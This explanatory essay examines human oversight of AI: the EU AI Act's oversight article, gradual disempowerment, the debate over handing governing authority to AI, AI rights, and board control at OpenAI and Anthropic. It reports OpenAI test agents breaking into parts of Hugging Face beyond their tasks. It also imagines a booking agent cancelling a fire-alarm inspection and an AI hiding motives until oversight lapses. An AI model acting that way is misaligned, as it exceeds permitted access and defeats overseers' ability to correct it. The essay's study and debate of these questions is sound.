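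The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

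None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Even then, a company can keep selling a model that it launched before the deadline, without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

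The article covers overseers' understanding and power to intervene better than it covers their time and skill. It does not mention how long an overseer should have for each case or whether overseers should practise without AI, though its general requirement for effective oversight could cover both. The duty concerning automation bias looks weak, because the physicians in the 2025 trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

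### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents about algorithms in government. Many of them let an agency use an algorithm only if a person reviews its decisions, but according to Green, most research suggests people can't do this reliably. Green argues that the requirement therefore gives officials a false sense of security about faulty systems. When a system does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who approved the decision.

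Suppose a welfare office is considering software that wrongly accuses many honest claimants of fraud. The office would reject the software if it acted alone, but agrees to buy it once the seller promises that a caseworker will check every accusation. If caseworkers have two minutes for each file and confirm nearly everything, the office has approved the software because of a check that does little to protect claimants.

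Green proposes that an agency should have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could adopt the system only after public review and approval. The main decision would then be the public's choice of whether to adopt the system, rather than a caseworker's judgment in each case.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", and compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. In robotics, the loop is a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back, and a person can join it. Software that recommends whether to grant a loan usually has no such circuit, so applicants can't tell from the phrase what the reviewer sees or whether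 the reviewer ever changes a decision. European data protection rules on solely automated decisions also give companies a legal reason to mention a human.

Wilson and colleagues don't measure how often companies mislead people in this way, but they usefully advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Measuring how often reviewers override the system would be a start, but a low rate could mean either that the reviewers are passive or that the system is good. To tell which, someone has to check whether the reviewers catch the system's errors.

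Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight often fails, but think organisations can design it better. Green criticises oversight by a person who judges individual decisions as the algorithm makes them. Gaube and colleagues also include people who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. A hospital with such a team might have discovered how badly the sepsis model performed. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, so having a reviewer would not be enough by itself.

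This is a good reply to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, although Gaube and colleagues only propose a framework and do not show that organisations using it prevent more harm. It is a weaker reply to Green's worry about legitimising bad systems, because an agency can cite the need for oversight when it buys a system and then fail to pay for the staff. Gaube and colleagues also accept that effective oversight is sometimes impossible, and in those cases someone needs the power to refuse the system.

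### Meaningful control over an unattended agent

An AI agent that works alone for a day might still be under control in a useful sense, even though nobody can watch its every step. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates over autonomous weapons. Critics feared that armies would meet a demand for human involvement by employing someone to press a button whenever a light came on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control that such an operator would probably not satisfy.

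The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that people be able to trace what the system does to at least one human involved in its design or use. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision software, notes that under the theory this person must have a proper moral understanding of what the system does, so having signed a form is not enough.

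Suppose a housing association's repairs manager gives an agent a day to book repairs for 200 tenants, oldest requests first and within a fixed budget. While the agent is working, a tenant writes that the heating has failed in a flat with a newborn baby. The manager would want this repair moved ahead of older requests. If the agent moves it up, or stops to ask, it is tracking the manager's reasons, even if the manager doesn't know about the message. If it keeps to the original order, it follows its instructions exactly but fails the condition.

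*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* similarly describes tracking as a match between a system's behaviour and its controller's reasons, which does not require the controller to operate the system constantly. A person can also be in the loop without the system tracking their reasons. If a manager approved every booking on a screen that showed only dates and prices, the baby would make no difference to the result.

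Tracing could fail on the same day. Suppose the agent pays for the heating repair by cancelling the building's fire-alarm inspection. The manager knew why the inspection mattered but not that the agent could cancel contracts, while the developer knew it could but knew nothing about this building. A complete log would show what happened, but no one person had understood both the agent's powers and the stakes. The association could reduce this risk by limiting what the agent may do without asking and putting someone in charge who understands both.

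More capable agents may find tracking easier, because they can recognise why a newborn matters without a rule about newborns. But the theory requires a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", and good behaviour on one day is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a new situation. Tracing probably becomes harder, since fewer people can foresee what a more capable agent might do. Tracking also leaves open whose reasons should count. Tenants, the manager and the developer may disagree about who should come first, and the developer's training choices can influence this before the manager gives any instructions.

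### Losing influence without a takeover

The repairs manager could have full control over the agent and still use it to replace half the staff. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that many such replacements could gradually disempower people, even if each AI system does what its user wants.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. They think we underestimate how much this need matters because no society has ever been without it.

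Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI becomes cheaper and better than workers, companies that keep their staff will lose business to those that replace them. As wages fall, companies have less reason to produce what ordinary customers want, and workers can no longer put pressure on companies by going on strike. People might remain comfortable on benefits or income from shares while losing their say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy.

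Culture has depended on people to survive. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how much harm a lasting belief could do. If AI systems write, select and spread most of what people read and watch, ideas could survive without benefiting people. Human culture might also flourish yet become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which produce ambitious art but have little influence within the states around them.

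Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and to avoid provoking them too far. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with revenue from AI companies and automated security forces would depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to answer to taxpayers. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore voters at less risk to itself.

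These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against limits to AI. If the government replaces lost wages with benefits, people come to depend on a state that is ceasing to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible and, in the extreme, could cut people off from what they need to survive.

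### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

History supports this premise only in part. Slave economies depended on the labour of people they treated appallingly, so being needed is not enough to protect people. People may also sometimes be protected without being needed. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but many of whom vote. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, perhaps because it was already one when it found the oil. These cases suggest that established rights can outlast some of the bargaining power that helped people win them. They don't refute the premise, because pensioners used to work and Norway still needs workers and soldiers.

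The argument also depends on AI replacing human work on a scale that earlier machines did not. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite extensive automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with more complex ones, whereas AI could eventually do both. They suggest tracking the labour share and how many major business decisions AI systems make. A large and lasting fall in the labour share would be evidence for this part of their argument, though it wouldn't show that governments had stopped answering to voters.

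Perhaps institutions could keep one another in check. Governments can tax AI companies, and voters can remove governments that neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence runs both ways, citing the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco, so the example shows only that a rich industry can delay controls.

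A gradual process should also give people time to respond while their votes still count. Competition between countries is the harder problem, because a country that keeps people in its army, offices and factories may fall behind one that replaces them. Each country may therefore keep replacing people even if all would prefer to stop.

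## If an AI would decide better, should people still lead?

Competition might push people out of power against their wishes, but some people who work on AI think humanity should give up power on purpose under the right conditions. They argue that if an AI system became wiser and kinder than any government, people would be better off under its authority than under their own. By November 2026 this view was known as "handoverism" and had many critics.

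The essayist Scott Alexander defended handing control to AI in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, the first part of a newsletter series on the debate, that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety rejects this. Handoverists put human interests first, but think those interests might be best served by putting aligned AI systems, which reliably pursue the goals people meant them to have, in positions of control.

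Alexander describes five versions, and their names suggest what each would involve. "Kemalist AI" recalls the Turkish army, which for decades saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular republic and removed elected governments it thought had betrayed that republic. An AI guardian would presumably leave everyday politics to people and step in only to protect the basic rules. "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI model, would run the government, and a "Parliament of Angels" would put AI systems in the legislature. "Night Watchman" is the philosophers' term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The last version is "God", which Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands Alexander to favour. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

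An AI that makes few decisions can still have more power than one that makes many, if nobody can overrule it. An AI president might have to win elections, but voters might be unable to dismiss an AI guardian, just as Turkish voters could not dismiss the generals, even though the guardian sounds like the mildest of these roles.

### Is government a service that people can automate?

The argument for handover needs three premises:

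1. A government is there to provide services, such as safety, justice and roads.
2. People may automate a service if a machine would provide it better.
3. A capable, well-aligned AI would provide the services of government better than people do.

It follows that people may let an AI govern, and if it would govern much better, that they probably should.

Much of what governments do is a service in this sense. Few people mind whether an official or a program renews their passport, provided it arrives. But a government also decides which services to provide, who pays for them and who goes without. People who lose a vote on taxes still have to pay, and can't go elsewhere as they could if they disliked a restaurant. So the premise fits administration much better than lawmaking.

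In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) replies that, on several plausible views, the quality of its decisions makes a system of government desirable, whether or not the public has any input. Anyone who accepts such a view can treat lawmaking as one more service. But people who think citizens are entitled to a share in making the laws will reject that premise, and the argument gives them no reason to accept it.

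Supporters of handing decisions to AI often start with self-driving cars. In *Scoop*, an Axios report on the dispute, Mills (2026) describes their argument that once statistics show autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. This is a good argument about cars, but legislatures differ from cars in ways that matter here.

| | Self-driving car | Medical protocol | Legislature |
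|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The passenger | The doctors who write it | The members, who answer to voters |
| What would show that it works? | Fewer deaths and injuries | More patients recovering | No measure that everyone accepts |
| Can someone refuse it? | Passengers can travel another way | Patients can decline treatment | Laws also bind people who voted against them |
| Who can withdraw it? | Regulators | The profession or the hospital | Voters, at the next election |

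A hospital's protocol for treating strokes may work better than doctors' individual judgement, and doctors who follow it give up some discretion. It also involves value judgements, such as how much risk of bleeding to accept for a better chance of recovery. But doctors can depart from it when a patient is unusual, and the profession can rewrite it if the results are poor. The legislature makes the laws that govern both the car and the protocol, so people who automate driving and stroke treatment can use it to reverse those decisions later. If they automate the legislature as well, they may have no way left to reverse any decision.

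Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters in a representative democracy already hand their power to politicians. This shows that self-government doesn't require people to make every decision themselves. But voters can take the power back at the next election, so the analogy supports an AI president whom voters can remove, but offers little support for giving power to an AI that nobody can remove.

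Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons to expect an AI to govern better than people. Developers can train an AI to be honest and compassionate, whereas evolution did not select humans for virtue. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would also be better at answering hard questions, such as how to prevent small groups from using new technology to threaten everyone. Finally, some decisions may have to be made faster than any person can think. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but would otherwise expect to prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

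The point about speed is strong for narrow emergencies, such as stopping a cyberattack, though people can authorise an emergency response in advance, as they do with automatic brakes. The comparison with presidents is weaker, because a chatbot that gives a reasonable answer about tax policy doesn't have to get the policy through a hostile parliament or resist a donor who helped it into office. AI systems have recently solved famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof, but nobody can check in the same way whether a country should spend more on pensioners or on children. An AI could still be very useful for such decisions by predicting what each choice would do.

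### How sure would people have to be?

Even supporters of handing control to AI don't want to do it yet. Bentham's Bulldog would first want strong evidence that AI systems have no hidden motives, are good at moral philosophy and are willing to revise their values. The systems would also need to have stable preferences and be far more intelligent than people. They would have to prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people would then spend some time making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

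These conditions are sensible, but the tests can't show how an AI would act when nobody can stop it. That situation matters most, and it would first arise after the handover. An AI that runs a company well does so while courts, regulators and its developer can stop it. If it had hidden motives, it would have good reason to behave until they no longer could. Teslo also says it is unclear how people could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that researchers might discover a system's motives by examining its internal workings, which would help if the methods became reliable enough.

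Developers are a long way from this kind of assurance. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), a post launching the company's policy blog, that the agents went beyond their tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated. The incident is weak evidence of what future systems will be like, but it shows that developers can badly misjudge their current ones.

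If a handover is irreversible, people need to be surer before they agree to it. Suppose a successful handover is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and a future in which people stay in charge is worth h. If the AI is aligned with probability p, the expected value of handing over is p, so it is the better bet only if

p > h

Someone who thinks people would achieve 80% of what is possible should want to be more than 80% sure that a handover to the AI would succeed. Bentham's Bulldog is far more pessimistic, guessing that a future run by people would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on a sensible compromise between moral theories. They also guess that, if there are moral truths to discover, the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. In that case, people would achieve less than 1% of what is possible, and a handover with a 2% chance of success would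 have a higher expected value than human rule.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well people would do without a handover. The low guess for h depends on the idea that almost all the value at stake lies in using the resources of space well, perhaps to support enormous numbers of happy digital minds. Someone who cares mostly about people on Earth will put h much higher. Some failures could also be worse than 0, for instance if the AI created suffering on a large scale, which would raise the required probability.

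Even by Bentham's Bulldog's numbers, it would be better to wait before handing over. If ten years of testing and repairs raised p from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected value would rise by 0.4, at least 40 times the value they assign to a future run by people. Ten years is a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years. Their essay is about whether to hand over rather than when, though they worry that trying to prevent a handover now would make it less likely ever to happen.

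Making the handover reversible would reduce the risk. But if people could take back authority whenever they liked, they would still have the final say. That would be ordinary delegation on a very large scale, and supporters of the "God" version want the AI to have more authority than that.

### Whose values would the AI have?

Someone also has to choose a governing AI's values. To avoid fixing today's values forever, Bentham's Bulldog would choose an AI that reflects on moral questions and changes its mind. If there are no moral truths for it to find, Bentham's Bulldog thinks it should act like a parliament, with seats divided in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In their example, half the seats go to people who want the largest possible total wellbeing, 20% to people who think a new life adds value only if it goes well enough, and 30% to people who hold a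 "person-affecting" view, which is roughly that an act is good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone in particular.

This is an attractive way to handle moral disagreement, but it moves the choice of values to an earlier stage. Somebody has to decide what counts as ideal reflection, and whether the parliament should represent animals or digital minds. A Christian might say that reflection should include prayer, while a utilitarian might say that prayer would bias it. The developer would have to settle such questions, or leave them to training, before the AI could reflect.

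If a small group chose the AI's values, handing control to AI could mean rule by that group. Keeping AI obedient to people carries a similar danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These numbers are gut estimates, but the reasoning behind them is a good argument for AI systems that sometimes disobey, because machines with scruples might refuse to carry out a coup that a perfectly obedient army of machines would carry out.

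But people don't have to hand control to an AI for it to refuse to take part in a coup. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd without claiming a right to govern the country. A developer could likewise train an AI to refuse certain orders while leaving people to decide what should happen instead.

### Would a perfect ruler have the right to rule?

Several philosophers have given reasons to think that an AI wouldn't have the right to rule even if it were wise and benevolent and everyone could see that it worked. Most of them were writing about human rulers.

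In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund considers an old argument for rule by the wise. The argument is that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know better than the rest which ones are better, and that those people should therefore rule. Estlund is willing to accept the first two claims but rejects the conclusion, because knowing better than other people doesn't give someone authority over them. For example, you might be able to invest a friend's money better than they could, but that doesn't give you the right to take control of it.

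Estlund thinks that political authority needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise. An AI might overcome some of this disagreement. If it cured diseases and predicted every recession, people could not reasonably deny that it was good at medicine and economics. Moral wisdom is harder to demonstrate, because people judge a moral adviser partly by whether its advice seems right to them. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to hold some moral views that people don't. Those views might be correct, but many people would see them as evidence that the AI had gone wrong.

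Estlund does allow for some authority without consent. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund argues that the passenger may have a duty to obey even without having agreed to, because refusing to agree would be wrong. A superintelligent AI might claim authority on similar grounds during a fast-moving disaster. The claim would be harder to make in normal times, since the flight attendant's authority ends with the emergency.

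Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a different reason for objecting to a benevolent ruler. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, the absence of anyone's unchecked power to interfere in your life. He says a slave with a kind master is unfree, even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, because the slave depends on the master's continuing good will. On this view, people ruled by a benevolent AI would be unfree even if it never did anything they disliked.

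A supporter of handover could answer that an aligned AI isn't like a master whose mood might change. Pettit doesn't think all interference is domination. A law that restricts people needn't dominate them if something forces the lawmakers to follow the people's interests as the people see them. Perhaps alignment could constrain an AI in the same way. But constitutions restrain governments because courts, voters and officials can enforce them. If nobody can correct the AI, people depend on its alignment much as they would depend on a master's good character, however reliable it is. If somebody can correct it, they hold the final power, so people have not fully handed it over. An AI free to revise its own values, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, makes the problem worse because it might come to reject the interests it started by serving.

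The better reply is that people dominate one another too. Some live at the mercy of a violent husband or a corrupt police force, and an AI that protected them could reduce domination overall. Pettit accepts a powerful state for this kind of reason, provided the people control it. So the ideal of non-domination doesn't always rule out handing control to an AI. Someone living under a brutal dictator could reasonably prefer an AI guardian, though a citizen of a tolerable democracy would lose much more by accepting one.

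John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure decisions and limit what people can contribute to them. *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that public decisions can lose legitimacy when people can't take part in them or understand the reasons for them, even if the results improve. For example, an AI might refuse a family a council flat after taking account of every other applicant, the likely births and deaths in the city, and thousands of other facts. The decision may be correct, but the family has no way to argue with it.

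Human governments are also hard to understand, and an AI could spend an hour explaining its decision to the family, which no housing office would do. This would be an improvement if the explanation were accurate. The family also needs someone who has to listen when they reply. An AI government could run a good appeals system, but the AI would decide whether to keep it.

Running your own life, with the freedom to make mistakes, also has value, and many people think the same of running a country. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes watching a friend set a new world record for the fastest completion of the video game *Pokémon Blue* by prompting Claude for a couple of days. The friend had never tried to set a record in the game before. A record obtained that way is an odd achievement, and a well-run society might likewise mean less to its citizens if they had no part in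 running it.

People shouldn't accept this argument too quickly, because others may be harmed if they do. If an AI government would save a million children a year, those children would be harmed most by everyone else's choice to govern themselves. But people don't have to give the AI authority to benefit from what it knows. A parliament could adopt the AI's recommendations on child health and keep the right to reject them. Self-government would then do harm only if the parliament rejected good advice or was slow to act on it. Bentham's Bulldog expects this harm to be very large, because people rarely change their behaviour in response to moral arguments. That seems too pessimistic about child health, since governments already spend heavily on vaccines that experts recommend. People may well reject stranger proposals, such as filling space with digital minds, and they may be right to.

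A referendum would partly answer Teslo's question about where the consent of most of humanity comes into a handover, but it would also bind people who voted against it and everyone born later. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people shouldn't be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. An irreversible handover goes further, since the voters would also give up the freedom of people who had no vote.

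### If AI systems have interests of their own

The objections so far are based on the assumption that only people have a claim to govern themselves. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, permanent human rule might wrong them. Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that some AI systems could realistically be conscious in the near future. People could then create huge numbers of conscious beings and put them to work without giving them any say in the laws that govern them.

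Bentham's Bulldog argues that this possibility makes the democratic objection count against keeping humans in charge, since a future without a handover might disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. They propose giving digital minds basic political and economic rights. These minds could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, much as each new generation gradually takes over from its parents. Power would pass to AI through the extension of rights that liberal societies already value. As a compromise, they suggest that people could keep control of nearby resources and leave distant parts of space to AI.

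Being human isn't enough to justify human leadership. But an interest in being treated well doesn't by itself bring a right to vote. The law protects animals because they can suffer, yet they can't vote, and children have many rights before they can vote. The usual reason for excluding both is that they can't understand the choices, which would not apply to an AI that understood politics better than most adults. A better reason for caution about giving AI systems a vote is that nobody yet knows how to tell whether they have interests, and a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

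Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) raises the further problem of copying. If each copy of an AI had a vote, a rich company could win an election by making ten million copies the week before, all with the values it had trained into them. This would give extra voting power to whoever owned the most computers. Before digital minds could vote, a society would need rules about who may create them and how many.

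Some people simply favour their own species. *why i am not a successionist* compares this to preferring your own family to strangers with similar traits, and traces that preference to biology. This is a good answer to someone who says that people should make way for a superior successor, because parents don't have to give their children's home to a more deserving family. The comparison is a weaker reason for denying AI systems any political rights, because loving your family doesn't entitle you to stop your neighbours from voting.

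Pope Leo XIV has opposed rights for AI on different grounds. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. If an AI agent were a legal person, a company whose agent emptied a customer's bank account might try to avoid responsibility by telling the customer to sue the agent.

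The law could prevent this by making companies liable for their agents. Companies are legal persons, yet courts can still hold their directors responsible in some cases. Ball similarly proposes that an AI's high-stakes actions must be traceable to a responsible person or human-controlled organisation. But holding people responsible for what AI systems do doesn't settle what people owe those systems. If a system could suffer, a law could forbid cruelty to it without making it a legal person.

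### Who supports a handover?

It is hard to tell how many people in AI want a handover, because many who expect one don't want it. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Ball described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. Ball said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website on 18 November, with a note that the views were personal.

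Ball rejects the consensus and argues that its supporters have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. If they had been told five or ten years ago what AI can now do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence against a rapid handover, but weaker evidence about systems much more capable than today's. The Harvard Crimson reports that Ball accepted that the optimistic view could be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.

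Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay appeared. She opens with someone who builds AI at a large company and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity. This person would have preferred a different outcome, but saw no other option once superintelligence exists and thought it much better than everyone dying. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is based on conversations, not a survey, and includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are resigned to it.

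On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. It also described an old Anthropic slide containing the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box", which came to light during a lawsuit. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often publicly argued for human control.

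Rival executives had already begun to speak out. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people should have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Wang, Altman and Ball all work for Anthropic's competitors, and stand to gain if customers and politicians see Anthropic as the company that wants machines to rule. So what they say or imply about Anthropic's views should be treated with care, though their arguments against handover are no weaker for it. Mills adds that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions feeds a public backlash. Every company, including Anthropic, therefore has a commercial reason to disown the idea.

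Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is a good one, and most of the past remarks Mills collected are consistent with it. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Driving and surgery are tasks in this sense. He has also said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its enemies used them first. An elected government could authorise such weapons and still govern, though a decision to kill is much more serious to delegate than a decision to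 brake.

Two other remarks are harder to classify. In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems could lead scientific research and give orders to people. People would then no longer lead the work, though they could still govern the society in which it happened. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That would give AI systems a large part of governing, but Amodei offered it only as a possibility and added that their judgement might derive from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse.

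Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer Amodei's support for handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff", according to Parekh. But colleagues' statements are better evidence about the company than about Amodei personally, and expecting a handoff is different from favouring one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts that the 2023 slide ever went through full corporate approval. On the public record, Amodei favours giving AI a great deal of authority over particular kinds of work, but the claim that he wants it to govern remains unproven.

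### Would any alternative last?

Mowshowitz thinks AI companies know that handing control to AI is deeply unwanted and have no better plan. He dislikes the idea too, but argues that every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI.

Competition is one reason to expect human leadership to be unstable. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations of every kind end up handing more over to AI because those that do succeed. The same pressure drives gradual disempowerment. It also discourages safeguards, since banks that require human approval for large trades may lose customers to banks that don't.

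The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using AI to keep people in control. Trustworthy systems would monitor the others and stay far enough ahead to prevent any untrustworthy system from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Parekh hopes instead for billions of AI systems working for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. That would spread power more widely at first, but each person would face the same pressure as the banks to let their AI decide more.

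Rules can sometimes withstand this pressure. The law in most countries bars factories from employing young children, even where it would be cheaper, and it binds their competitors too. A state could also require human approval for large trades, or reserve lawmaking for elected people, since its parliament has no faster competitor within the country. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger for relations between countries, where no common authority can enforce such a rule, and it is strongest in war. It also depends on superintelligent systems being so much better than people that even a state would lose too much by restraining them.

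If he is right about that, his argument still doesn't show that an AI would be entitled to rule, because being unable to stop something isn't the same as agreeing to it. But people who want to keep authority over society would have to assert it when someone decides whether to build a superintelligent system, because it would be too late once the system exists.

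## Who decides today which AI systems are built?

At the end of 2026, the executives of a few companies usually decide which AI systems are built. Boards, investors, suppliers, staff and governments can all influence these executives, and some can stop a project, but few outsiders can start one.

| Who | Can start | Can shape | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Training a new model, launching a product | Training data, objectives, the model's values | Training or release |
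| Boards | Little directly | Strategy, by choosing the chief executive | Almost anything, by instructing or replacing the chief executive |
| Investors | A new company, by funding it | The pace, by attaching conditions to money | Expansion, by refusing more money |
| Chip and data-centre suppliers | Little directly | The size and timing of training | Training, if the developer can't find another supplier |
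| Safety teams | Tests | Fine-tuning and the standard for release | Little alone, since they mostly advise executives |
| Staff as a whole | Research ideas | Everyday design | A decision by their leaders, if enough of them threaten to leave |
| Governments | Systems they commission | Rules and purchases | Release, where the law lets them |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces this chain at one developer. Shareholders and a trust elect Anthropic's directors, the directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to build, train, release and price Claude. The directors have more formal power than the staff but usually come to a decision later. By the time they see a new model's test results, other people have chosen its data and training objective. The directors can then release, delay or shelve the model, but asking for a different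 one at that stage would be expensive.

### OpenAI's Foundation and the revolt of 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's board controlled. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed it to restructure on terms that kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects.

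The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, but it controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation can also halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. These formal powers are strong, but when the structure took effect, the two boards had nearly the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

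OpenAI's board also had strong powers on paper. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Investors also put great pressure on the board, and Altman was back within four days (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

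People still dispute why the board acted. Fortune mentions reports that it acted partly over safety concerns, while Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that found a breakdown in trust. Whatever the reason, the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. The Foundation would face the same problem if it tried to stop a model that most of the staff wanted to release.

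### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between its founders and a trust, as described in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

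According to the final prospectus, Anthropic's board has seven seats (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust fills four of them, though one of the four needs an additional approval. The general vote fills the other three, so the founders control those.

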